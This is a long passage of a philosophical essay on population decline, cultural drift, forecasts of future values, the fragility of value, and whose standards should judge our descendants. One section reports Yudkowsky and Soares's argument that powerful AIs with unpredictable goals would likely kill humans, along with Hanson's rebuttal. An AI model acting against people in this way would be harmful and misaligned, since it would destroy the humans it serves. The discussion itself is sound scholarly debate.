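The forecast assumes that groups with large families will continue to have them. Arenberg and colleagues examined how many children women had by the age of 30 in 48 countries with nearly 45 per cent of the world's people. In all but two countries, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children on average than those born in the early 1950s. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling, and urban or rural residence, and the number fell in every group. In the United States, religious women still have more children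 than others, but in both groups women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer than those born in the 1940s.

Small differences can decide whether such a group grows. In one of their examples, women in a high-fertility group average 1.2 daughters and other women average 0.33. The group keeps 80 per cent of its own children, and 25 per cent of other children join it. The whole population then shrinks by about 1.3 per cent a generation in the long run. If the group kept 82 per cent of its children, the population would slowly grow.

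Hanson could fairly reply that the Amish and Haredim are far more insular than religious Americans in general, and have far more children than this example supposes. But the forecast then depends on a few groups staying this insular and having this many children for two centuries, while they grow 2,000-fold. A community of 5 billion would be most of the world's population, so it could hardly live apart from the modern world.

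*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) predicts that the decline will end much sooner because family size is inherited. According to Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the paper finds that the average rises to 2.21 children per woman by 2100, instead of 1.82 without inheritance. Hanson is suspicious because no such effect rescued ancient Rome or reversed the past few centuries of falling birth rates. One of the paper's authors replied that anyone who expects a long decline must explain how culture could keep cancelling an effect that builds up with every generation. Hanson's suspicion is also in tension with his own forecast, which relies on the same kind of selection working more slowly.

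Fertility may be falling because old habits have stopped working in new conditions, rather than because selection is broken. Hanson considers this alternative in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*. For instance, contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children, and pensions replace children as support in old age. He suggests that healthy selection would correct such mistakes about 5.5 times faster, but he got that figure by asking five chatbots, so it is very weak evidence.

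World culture may also be less uniform than Hanson thinks. Nunn notes that values vary much more within countries than between them, and people in one country often disagree bitterly about religion, sex and authority. Hanson could reply that selection needs whole communities with different norms, not just individuals who disagree.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay based on an interview with Hanson, calls his prediction that innovation will collapse the least convincing part of his argument. It quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks modern research depends more on specialised institutions than on the number of people. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing, but doubted that it would arrive before innovation collapsed, a doubt that is harder to maintain now. He also thinks AI would not stop the drift in norms unless AIs developed cultures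 independent of ours.

More basically, it is unclear for whom drift is a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replace a badly adapted culture, selection is working as it should. Hanson asks people to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he fears, such as liberty and innovation, matter mainly to people inside the present culture. His best reply is that a culture that dies out cannot achieve any of its other goals. This gives people who love their culture a reason to want it to survive, but not a reason to accept every change that would help it survive, since those changes might leave little of the culture except its name.

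### Forecasting future values

In 2021 the philosopher John Danaher proposed a systematic study of how values may change, which he called axiological futurism, after axiology, the study of what is valuable. He thinks forecasters spend too much time on future technology and too little on what future people will want from it. His method is to map the possible combinations of values and ask which ones technology and social change make more likely. For example, he considers whether individuals, groups or artificial intelligence will do most of a society's thinking. A society that relies on individual minds might prize autonomy, while one that relies on groups might prize solidarity.

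Forecasts of how values will change can affect how they change. If people learn that their grandchildren will probably care little about privacy, they might stop defending it, or they might teach their children to value it more. Gwern finds it odd to predict moral progress, because anyone who knew what people would later recognise as right could adopt it now. But this is a problem only for those who think the change will be an improvement, since people have no reason to adopt values they expect to spread but think are worse.

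### Evidence that could decide between the accounts

If prosperity made people tolerant, a century of decline should make them less so, whereas if arguments did, tolerance should mostly survive, at least wherever people still taught those arguments. The Gulf oil states are a partial test of the first explanation, since they became rich in energy within a lifetime but kept strict gender hierarchies for decades. This is evidence against a simple link between energy and values, though Morris could say that selling oil doesn't change how people work the way factories did.

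Studies of migrants could help show which things people value for their own sake and which they value only as a means. Suppose a family moves from a village where sons support their parents in old age to a country with good pensions. If the preference for sons disappears once everyone trusts the pensions, it was a means to security in old age. If their great-grandchildren still prefer sons, even though they know the preference serves no purpose, Hanson is probably right that people value such things for their own sake.

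Researchers can also test directly whether arguments change people's values. In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 American students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group thought it wrong to eat meat from factory farms, against 29 per cent of the second. The share of the first group's larger campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the second group's did not change. Arguments can therefore have some effect, but some of the students had also watched a video, which may have taught them new facts about farms without changing what they cared about. Detecting a lasting change in values would also require measurements years later.

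All this evidence comes from people with much the same kind of brain. Mowshowitz says he would be mostly content if a civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC filled the galaxy. He thinks human biology explains why he can accept most past cultures. If he is right, the stability of human values in the past is no reason to expect the same stability in descendants with very different minds.

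## How much worth is lost when values differ a little

The fragility of value is the thesis that even slightly wrong values would cost the future most of its worth. On this view, descendants who kept nine-tenths of our values would build a future less than half as good by our standards. If the thesis is true, slow changes in values could be disastrous even if nobody dies of them. If it is false, people can be much more relaxed about who inherits the future.

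### Leaving out one value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the dangers of AI, claimed that unless the goals that shape the future inherit human morality reliably and in detail, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and purposes he could never understand. But he thinks that if that inheritance fails, the likely result is dull rather than strange, and his usual example is a universe full of paperclips.

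A mind with almost every human value but no dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they were about anything real. It could feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might value everything people value except conscious experience, and go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last case is possible. He thinks more than one of these losses would be fatal, but he does not think every loss would be.

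Yudkowsky disagreed with people who say that any intelligent mind would get bored because boredom usefully makes creatures look for something better. He argued that this usefulness justifies only a limited amount of exploring. A mind that wanted the best result might test a million options and then repeat the best one for ever. People want novelty for its own sake because they happened to evolve that way. He gave evolved aliens better odds than badly designed AIs. He thought such aliens would probably have something like pleasure and pain and might share our boredom, but would probably lack a sense of humour.

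Katja Grace pointed out that the examples are unusual because each is a very specific way of being slightly different. Each removes a value altogether, whereas descendants might only care about it less. But Yudkowsky has sometimes made the broader claim that if someone began to mutate an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI built from it would fall rapidly.

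### Rules that agree on familiar cases

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith gives the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for the broader claim. It is a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. Two goals can favor nearly the same choices among ordinary options. But anyone who pursues one goal to the extreme searches a far larger set of options, where the two goals may no longer agree. The option that does best by the wrong goal may then be no better by the right one than an option picked at random.

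For example, suppose a life gets points for pleasure, variety and contact with reality, and its true worth is the three scores multiplied together. Of ten familiar lives, the first scores 1 on all three qualities, the second scores 2 on all three, and so on up to 10. A rule that ignores variety still ranks these ten correctly. Now suppose people learn to design lives and can divide 300 points among the three qualities in any whole-number amounts, which allows 45,451 combinations. The table compares the true rule with three faulty ones that all rank the ten familiar lives correctly.

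| How the rule treats the variety score | Best life by that rule (pleasure, variety, reality) | True worth of that life, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it in full | 100, 100, 100 | 100% |
| Takes its square root | 120, 60, 120 | 86% |
| Takes its tenth root | 143, 14, 143 | 29% |
| Ignores it | 150, 0, 150 | 0% |

A life picked at random would have about 45 per cent of the best life's worth on average. Ignoring variety is worse than choosing at random, because the designer gives all of variety's points to the other two qualities. A designer who only undervalues variety can still do quite well. This supports Grace's complaint, since forgetting a value is a very different mistake from giving it somewhat too little weight. The example also assumes that the qualities multiply. If they added up instead, every division of the 300 points would be equally good, and ignoring variety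 would make no difference.

Human moral systems may diverge in a similar way. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share several stops and then run to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But if each group took its principles to the extreme, Alexander suggests, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers might spend all their time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

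"Complexity of value", an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, explains why an AI's good behaviour might not carry over to new cases. An AI that learns to find the truth about many different problems will probably find it about unfamiliar ones too, because the same core method works for all of them. According to the complexity thesis, morality has no such simple core, so an AI that does the right thing in several cases may still do the wrong thing in a very different one.

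Carlsmith does not think any of this is conclusive. He says its defenders need to explain much more about when and why two similar goals diverge.

### Middling scores multiplied together

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion in *No Easy Eutopia*, without assuming that a single mind drives the future towards one goal. They model a future's worth as the product of its scores, each between 0 and 1, on several independent factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 0.5 on each of five factors is worth only about 3 per cent of the maximum. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only about 0.02 because of the 0.03.

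If there are five factors, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average future is again worth about 3 per cent. A future better than three-quarters of the rest is worth only 3.4 per cent. The best in 1,000 is worth about 48 per cent, and only about 15 in 1,000 are worth at least half that. Personal wealth follows a similar pattern, since people who do well on every factor that makes someone rich can end up hundreds of times wealthier than those who do well on most of them.

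But the factors may not be independent. A society wise enough to treat artificial minds well might also share out space well. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth 17 per cent instead of 3. The model also lets any factor fall to zero, and perhaps some cannot. If none could fall below a half, the average would be 24 per cent. Both figures leave much room for improvement, but they make the danger look much less extreme.

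A narrow target can also be easy to hit if people aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses the separate question of whether powerful people would agree about what is good and want to bring it about.

### Moral theories with and without a ceiling

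Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. They call a moral theory "fussy" if it implies that such futures are very unlikely (below 1 per cent, say) when people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. On an "easygoing" theory, a much wider range of futures would count as mostly great. They argue that nearly every plausible theory is fussy.

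The simplest case is a theory on which value has no limit and twice the resources can produce twice the good. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even a civilisation that filled every galaxy within reach could fall far short if the best ways of using resources are far better than the rest. As evidence that they are, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. They suspect that he was exaggerating, and nobody has a reliable unit for such comparisons. Still, it would be surprising if most ways of using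 a galaxy were nearly as good as the best.

On theories that put no limit on value, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of the common-sense utopia, which fills only one solar system. This alarming result is one reason to think that value has a ceiling, so that each extra galaxy adds less than the one before. A ceiling might seem to make a near-best future easier to reach, because a fairly small civilisation could get close to it.

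Moorhouse and MacAskill think this usually fails. MacAskill told Oscar D that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe changes little, because humanity contributes such a small part of the total and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch.

The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how the theory combines good and bad. In the table, *x* solar systems have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), so one good solar system is worth half the ceiling. The second column scores the good and bad systems separately and subtracts the bad score from the good one. The third subtracts the number of bad systems from the number of good ones before applying the formula.

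| Future | Good and bad scored separately | Bad subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 good system | 50% | 50% |
| 10²² systems, 1 of them bad | 50% | almost 100% |
| 10²² systems, 9 of them bad | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,001 good systems and 1,000,000 bad | almost 0% | 50% |

When the theory scores good and bad separately, nine bad solar systems among ten thousand billion billion are enough to lose almost all of the future's value. If bad things count for more than good ones, even fewer are enough. Subtracting the bad from the good before scoring lets a wider range of futures score well, but it has drawbacks. A million utopias and a million hells cancel out, and adding one more utopia then takes the total from no better than extinction to halfway to the best. Someone who holds this theory may also have to prefer one option even when another gives the universe as a whole better odds of reaching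 every level of value.

These are real difficulties for easygoing theories, but Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only theories on which people can rank every pair of futures and express the differences as numbers. Someone who thinks two very different good futures cannot be ranked against each other could reject the whole classification.

People who are unsure which theory is right might try to average them. Suppose the common-sense utopia is worth 0.01 per cent of the best future on a theory without a ceiling, and 80 per cent on each of two theories with one. If all three are equally likely, the average is about 53 per cent, which makes the target look wide. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because of what it would have implied in the 1920s, when astronomers began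 to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than anyone had thought. The discovery would have given everyone a reason to almost ignore the theory without a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give that theory more influence, which makes the combined view fussy too, though they admit that such comparisons are very difficult. A critic could add that letting the theory with the biggest numbers dominate brings back the reckless gamble that made a ceiling attractive.

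### Other people, and your later self

The argument about extremes applies to any two goals that differ, including those of two people. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy to repeat the best possible experience for ever, or to live inside machines that simulated a wonderful life. By Yudkowsky's standard, if such people had total power and still held these views on reflection, they would empty the future of value. Two utilitarians might read the same blogs and think in the same style, but one who wanted to maximise happiness would fill the universe with bliss, while one who wanted only to minimise suffering might leave it empty. Even people who all wanted to maximise pleasure could settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might think the others' futures almost worthless.

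Defenders of the argument could reply that humans have similar brains and would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He quotes Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, who expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of conflicting impulses that could be resolved in many different ways. Carlsmith observes that human minds also seem to be like this.

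The reasoning even applies to a single person. Your values might change slightly after you read a book or fall in love. If any small difference in values ruins the future, you cannot trust your later self with it, and the only safe ruler is you as you are now. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because it involves no faith in anyone else. He does not hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks many people, if given total power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject or qualify one of the premises, and the same qualification might then apply to descendants with unfamiliar minds.

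A reader of the essay objected to a related idea, that we are worse off whenever powerful beings with different values join the world. If that were true, population growth would be bad for us, because each newcomer reduces our share of power. But the reader doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good reason not to treat every difference in values as a threat. It does not refute the fragility thesis, though, because ordinary newcomers trade with us and obey the same laws, and the thesis is about what newcomers would do without such constraints.

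### Whether the argument condemns all change

Hanson objected on similar grounds in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he paraphrases them as arguing that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that evolution would produce creatures who like ice cream and sex with contraception. In his paraphrase, they conclude that we cannot predict what AIs will want once the AIs are powerful, and that most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. The argument adds that the AIs would probably not be happy afterwards either, because few possible states of mind are joyful.

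Hanson thinks this argument proves far too much, because selection and training will change all our descendants, not only artificial ones. He argues that if we divide future beings into a small group, us, and a big group, them, we cannot predict what they will want and they will be stronger than us, so by the same reasoning they will kill us. Some people told him that AIs differ because they will change faster, or because human desires are less pliable. He repeats that culture makes people pliable and can change their values quickly, and adds that how much beings experience matters more than how much time passes. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares see human value change as minor because they think culture matters little compared with DNA.

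He doubts three claims in particular:

- that joy and happiness are very rare among possible minds, since he thinks they are probably common;
- that past selection or training allows no predictions at all about what a mind will want;
- that people can influence such minds only early on, since there might be a long period in which people respond to what the minds do and reward what they like.

Mowshowitz replies to each claim in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*. He agrees that people can reasonably doubt the first, but says he would place no value on some worlds full of happy minds. He denies that the book makes the second claim. In reply to the third, he says he expects human influence to decline rapidly once AIs become far more capable than people. His second reply seems fair, since even in his paraphrase Hanson writes only that we learn "little" from training.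 But if we learn something from it, people have at least some means of making descendants they would welcome.

A commenter on Hanson's post made a comparison to engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not produce a working engine. A knowledgeable engineer can still improve an existing design, though random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. Similarly, people who love fun can deliberately create others who love it, but they cannot rely on chance to do so.

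This answers Hanson's charge for deliberate, well-informed changes, but much value change is not like that. In Hanson's own theory of cultural drift, nobody steers the norms of a whole society, and Morris attributes the great shifts of the past to selection. If values break as easily as engines, we should therefore worry about ordinary human drift too. But anyone who thinks people are still worth something after thousands of years of mostly unguided change should doubt that values are so fragile. In 2009 Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours. Yudkowsky answered that the path looks fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us, a reply our descendants could also give about their own path.

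### When a small difference does little harm

Carlsmith later restated the thesis more carefully as the claim that if someone pursues one value system with extreme intensity, the resulting future will have little value by the standards of a slightly different one. He thinks this is false for some pairs of values. When he tries to picture the ideal futures that various people would choose on reflection, he would not be surprised if many of them were pretty great.

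One way to avoid the problem is to push less far. In the example with 300 points, suppose a designer who ignores variety starts from the best life but can move only 20 points from variety, split equally between the other two qualities. The result (110, 80, 110) still has 97 per cent of the best life's worth. Moving 60 points leaves 68 per cent, and only moving all 100 leaves nothing. Researchers have looked for ways to build powerful AIs that pursue their goals only mildly. The difficulty Carlsmith sees is that people who held back from pursuing their own values would seem to be choosing a worse future by their own standards. Mildness also would not help much if the values were very different, because a paperclip maker that pursued its goal only mildly would still create little that humans care about.

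Less may also be lost if values take few resources to satisfy. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist is no threat to people who want to fill the galaxies with happy lives, but someone who wants as many paperclips as possible would compete with them for every atom. Powerful descendants who cared even slightly about what we want could set aside a small share of the universe for it. That would satisfy people who wanted one good solar system, but a total utilitarian who received one system out of 10²² would have lost almost everything. Descendants who cared slightly might also not act on it, just as a person may wish every ant well and still never do anything for ants because other things matter more. People who mainly want to prevent suffering have less to fear from the loss of human values, since a universe of paperclips contains no suffering.

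Carlsmith observes that societies have never depended on everyone wanting the same things. They rely partly on checks and balances, which divide power so that no one person's values decide everything. But dividing power among many beings helps little if none of them values anything we do. If one wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they may fill the universe with both. Some readers suggested that groups might do better, because their members notice one another's mistakes and reward cooperation. Carlsmith finds the idea worth exploring but has not seen a convincing account of how it would work.

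Believing the thesis can make sharing harder. Suppose a group thinks the future would be worth 100 under its own control, 1 under its rivals' control, and nothing if it fought for power and lost. It would expect to gain from fighting if its chance of winning was above 1 per cent. If a credible promise of a fair share made the future under its rivals worth 90, it would expect to gain from fighting only if its chance of winning was above 90 per cent. The same reasoning applies whether the rivals are two groups of humans or humans and their artificial descendants. In either case, a promise is worth little unless whoever makes it will still be able and willing to keep it.

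## By whose standards descendants should be judged

If a small change in values ruins the future, it does so by the standards of people who held the old values. The people living in that future may think it splendid. Suppose our descendants abolish grief. When someone dies, everyone who loved them erases all memory of them, and by evening nobody knows that the person ever lived. These descendants are healthy, free and cheerful, and they think of mourning much as we think of surgery without anaesthetic. Many people today would find their world repellent, but whether it is a bad world depends on whose standards we use to judge it.

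| Standard | What it implies about the forgetters |
|---|---|
| Our present values | Their world is bad, however much they enjoy it |
| Our values on reflection | It is bad only if we would still object after learning more and thinking longer |
| The descendants' own values | It is good, because they love it |
| Moral truth, if there is any | It is good or bad whatever anyone thinks, so they and we could both be mistaken |

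Our present values are the easiest to consult, but it would be odd to treat them as the final test if we expect to learn more. Our descendants' own values are too easy to satisfy, since people conditioned to love a tyranny would approve of it. A stricter standard would be what our descendants would value on reflection. For example, descendants who forget people might change their minds about forgetting after a week of remembering someone.

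Moral realists hold that there are facts about value that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and anti-realists deny this. MacAskill points out that both can worry about the future. An anti-realist can usually replace the realist's "correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. The two standards can still differ, because a realist has to allow that even careful reflection might miss the truth.

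### The ancient Greeks

Hanson defends letting descendants choose their own values partly by asking whether we are glad the ancient Greeks did not impose theirs on us, and most of us are. Carlsmith replies that this proves little, because almost any creature is glad the process that made it did not aim at creatures with different values. If we filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad nobody had stopped us. The forgetters would be glad too, and so would the mourners who might have lived in their place.

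Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. On a traditional view of moral progress, we could explain to him why he was wrong and persuade him. If so, preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. This test can also give different answers for different changes. Aristotle might change his mind about slavery and still think, after hearing everything we had to say, that we neglect public life.

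Hanson cannot easily give the traditional answer, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. He therefore faces a dilemma. If the Greeks would welcome our values on reflection, their case is reassuring, but it gives us no reason to accept changes that we would reject on reflection. If they would be horrified even on reflection, following their example means allowing a future that would horrify us even on reflection. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be.

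Hanson could answer that each generation benefits from its ancestors' restraint and owes the same restraint to the next. But the Greeks may have shown no restraint. Carlsmith wonders how hard they tried to shape later people, and how far they succeeded. In Lantz's account, Hanson says his most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances, so he could also answer that a Greek might dislike our values only because he had never lived as we do. That would be a good reply to a Greek who had just arrived in our time, but not to one who fully understood our circumstances and was still horrified.

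Hanson's best answer is probably that the control needed to prevent such change could be worse than the change itself. An ancient Greek who hated modern values might still have preferred them to a world government that kept everyone Greek for 2,400 years. If both futures are bad, Hanson can consistently prefer the strange one. But this answer works only if the choice is between total control and none. Carlsmith argues that people who want to prevent worthless futures need not make today's opinions permanent, and should leave room for changes they would endorse on reflection.

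### Creating someone and altering someone

Hanson sometimes describes control over later values as brainwashing or lobotomy. Carlsmith uses an example to show why this can be wrong. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties and rules. You have not brainwashed Sally, because brainwashing overrides values that somebody already has, and Sally never existed.

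Sally would have objected if you had diverted the boulder, but Bill would have objected if you had left it alone, so their complaints do not settle what you should do. This is the non-identity problem again. Carlsmith still feels some discomfort about steering the boulder, because you would be deciding by yourself what kind of person comes to exist, and he thinks Hanson is right to notice this. But once you know you can move the boulder, leaving it alone is also a decision about who will exist.

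Real choices are often less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses parents who must decide whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant, ideally before the child is three. Deaf and hearing communities each offer goods that the other cannot, and whichever way the child grows up, the adult may be unable to imagine what the other life is like. The parents are altering someone who already exists but has not yet formed the values by which to judge the decision. Developers who train an AI also alter a system that already exists, and it may be unclear when that system becomes someone who could be brainwashed.

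Most influence on distant descendants will be of this mixed kind. A law that requires schools to teach children how to forget the dead would change the pupils and affect which people they later raise or build. The boulder example shows that shaping future values need not wrong anybody, but a defender of the law would still have to defend what it did to the pupils.

### Whether reflection would bring agreement

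If everyone who reflected carefully reached the same values, it would hardly matter whether we judged our descendants by our own values on reflection or by theirs. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that we should not count on such agreement. For it to produce a great future, most powerful people would have to find an accurate view of what is good and also act on it. Someone may, for example, help the poor without caring about the good in general, and would continue even after learning that something else did more good.

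People now agree widely about health, wealth and freedom, but that agreement may not last once they can design minds and have to choose between theories of what makes a life go well. Agreement can also come from pressure. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who start from the same spot and are bound to be close together after ten metres, but may not be after 100 miles. If two walkers' directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place, and people who expect agreement reject that assumption.

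AI advisers much wiser than any human might bring people's views closer together by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people would choose their own advisers, and might choose them as politicians do, to help carry out a worldview they already hold. They might also dislike the advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC, who might not be persuaded in an afternoon even if he would agree after a million years of thought.

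Growing wealth might make people more generous, since extra luxuries matter less to someone who already has plenty, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn some $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

### How moral truth would change the answer

If there is a moral truth, the forgetters' approval and our disgust are both evidence about it, and either could be misleading. We would have some reason to defer to descendants who had thought about it longer and better. Careful thinkers would also be more likely to end up with the same beliefs. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that most people would find the truth weird and so might not want to act on it. If believing that something is wrong necessarily weakens the desire to do it, people may avoid learning inconvenient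 truths. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it, in the way that many people think they ought to give more to charity but don't.

If there is no moral truth, what is good by your standards is closer to what you want, but agreement with others is less likely. On the simplest anti-realist view that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, a better outcome is one that you prefer, and different people prefer different things. On a more refined view, it is one that you would prefer on reflection. People would then have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their first reactions and how far they were willing to move from them. No way of deciding this could be uniquely correct unless there were an objective standard after all.

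Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that values are freer to diverge than beliefs because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, while nothing in the world similarly corrects values that are strange but consistent. Carlsmith adds that this applies to humans as well as AIs. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and reflection may not change that.

Anti-realists can therefore judge the forgetters by the values they themselves would hold on reflection, but they have no reason to expect the forgetters to agree. They also have less reason to defer to the forgetters. An extra 1,000 years of thinking by the forgetters matters to an anti-realist only if it was the kind of thinking the anti-realist would trust.

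Philosophers have used both moral agreement and disagreement as evidence about moral realism. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, many have argued that moral realism is false if some disagreements would persist among rational, open-minded people who knew all the relevant facts. Michael Huemer has argued for realism on the ground that the worldwide shift towards liberal values is best explained by people discovering moral truths. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the history fits anti-realism better. Future agreement might be no easier to interpret. If a billion copies of one mind all approved of forgetting the dead, their agreement would be little better evidence that forgetting the dead is right than the opinion of a single copy.

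### Bargaining without agreement

People who never agree may still be able to trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking the world is better, or that they have better met their moral obligations. For instance, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, he might start recycling in exchange for her no longer dropping litter. Similarly, a division of the galaxies like the one Baum and Owe propose could give both total utilitarians and people who want a pleasant, familiar utopia nearly everything they want.

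Sometimes the same resources can satisfy people with different values. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two religious groups who both want every galaxy for worship, but of different gods, have little to offer each other, and either might find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist.

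Trade is least useful to people who always want more resources, because they compete for the same galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about one in 100 of these competitors.

Threats are another danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to torture animals unless he gives her what she wants. He loses out if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses. A majority could also ban something that only a minority values, or a few people could hold all the power and have no need to bargain with anyone. Despite these problems, thinking about agreement and trade made MacAskill more hopeful. He once expected a surviving humanity to achieve less than 1 per cent of what it could, and now says 5 to 10 per cent.

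If the forgetters lived alongside people who wanted to remember, the two groups could bargain over public memorials, or over who may remember a friend they had in common. We cannot bargain with the forgetters because they do not exist yet, so until they do, the people who shape the future have to represent both sides.

### Lives we cannot imagine

Using any of these standards requires some idea of what the lives in question are like. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people what they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. People who cannot know what parenthood will be like for them may be unable to work out its expected value, and they may have different priorities once they are parents. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative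 Experience*, add that such changes limit what groups, as well as individuals, can plan.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a box has a good experience that they cannot describe. It is reasonable to look without knowing what the experience will be like. This is a good answer for prospective parents, who can ask millions of others, but no one has yet lived a posthuman life. Sarah Moss adds that reports can mislead people who differ from those who gave them. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do, a woman planning to refuse one should not put her own chances at a half. Descendants with very different minds might be exceptions to everything humans have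 reported.

Richard Pettigrew suggests that when preferences change, we should give weight to both the present self and the future ones. Suppose you rate a life with grief at 7 out of 10 and a life of forgetting at 2, but would rate forgetting at 9 once you had changed. If you gave the two selves equal weight, forgetting would score 5.5, which is less than 7, so you should refuse it. You should accept it only if your future self gets more than about 71 per cent of the weight.

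Paul objects that this treats your future self as if it were another person. That is less of a problem here, because our descendants will be other people. But they may vastly outnumber us, and if everyone counted equally, the method would amount to judging descendants by their own values. Whichever descendants we chose to create would also be judged acceptable, provided they liked the result.

Lawyers face a similar problem when they judge a policy by whether it makes people better off by their own standards. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out that this test gives no single answer for choices that change people deeply, because those people might be happy with either outcome. Paul and Sunstein think a direct measure of welfare might settle some cases, though it may be impossible to compare such different lives.

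Paul argues that there are limits to what we can know about how a life feels, but we often judge societies without knowing that. A person who has never been a slave can still know that slavery is wrong. We could ask whether forgetters may refuse the procedure, and whether a murderer can escape justice by making everyone forget the victim. We may be unable to tell whether forgetters' friendships are shallower than ours or only different, so we should judge only some aspects of their world.

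### Making posthumans in order to judge them

David Roden thinks we can judge posthuman lives only after some exist. Humans now depend on a network of languages, laws, cities and machines, which also depends on them. Unlike Bostrom, Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, defines posthumans as descendants whom technology has changed so much that they can live and reproduce outside this network. Any descendants of theirs also count as posthuman. Posthumans need not be cleverer or longer-lived than we are. They might think together without language, and lose the ability to hold beliefs that anyone could put into a sentence.

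Roden's argument begins with what he calls the posthuman impasse. Since our technology might produce posthumans, we seem to have a duty to assess that outcome. But if they differ from us as much as we differ from other primates, we may be unable to assess it, and ignoring it would be irresponsible. Roden thinks the important facts about posthumans will emerge only as they are created, so nobody can work them out in advance. He concludes that anyone with an interest in judging posthumans has an interest in making them or becoming one.

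He does not think posthumans would be impossible to understand in principle. He rejects the idea of a fixed human essence, which might have permanently limited what humans can understand. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens who could think in both our way and theirs.

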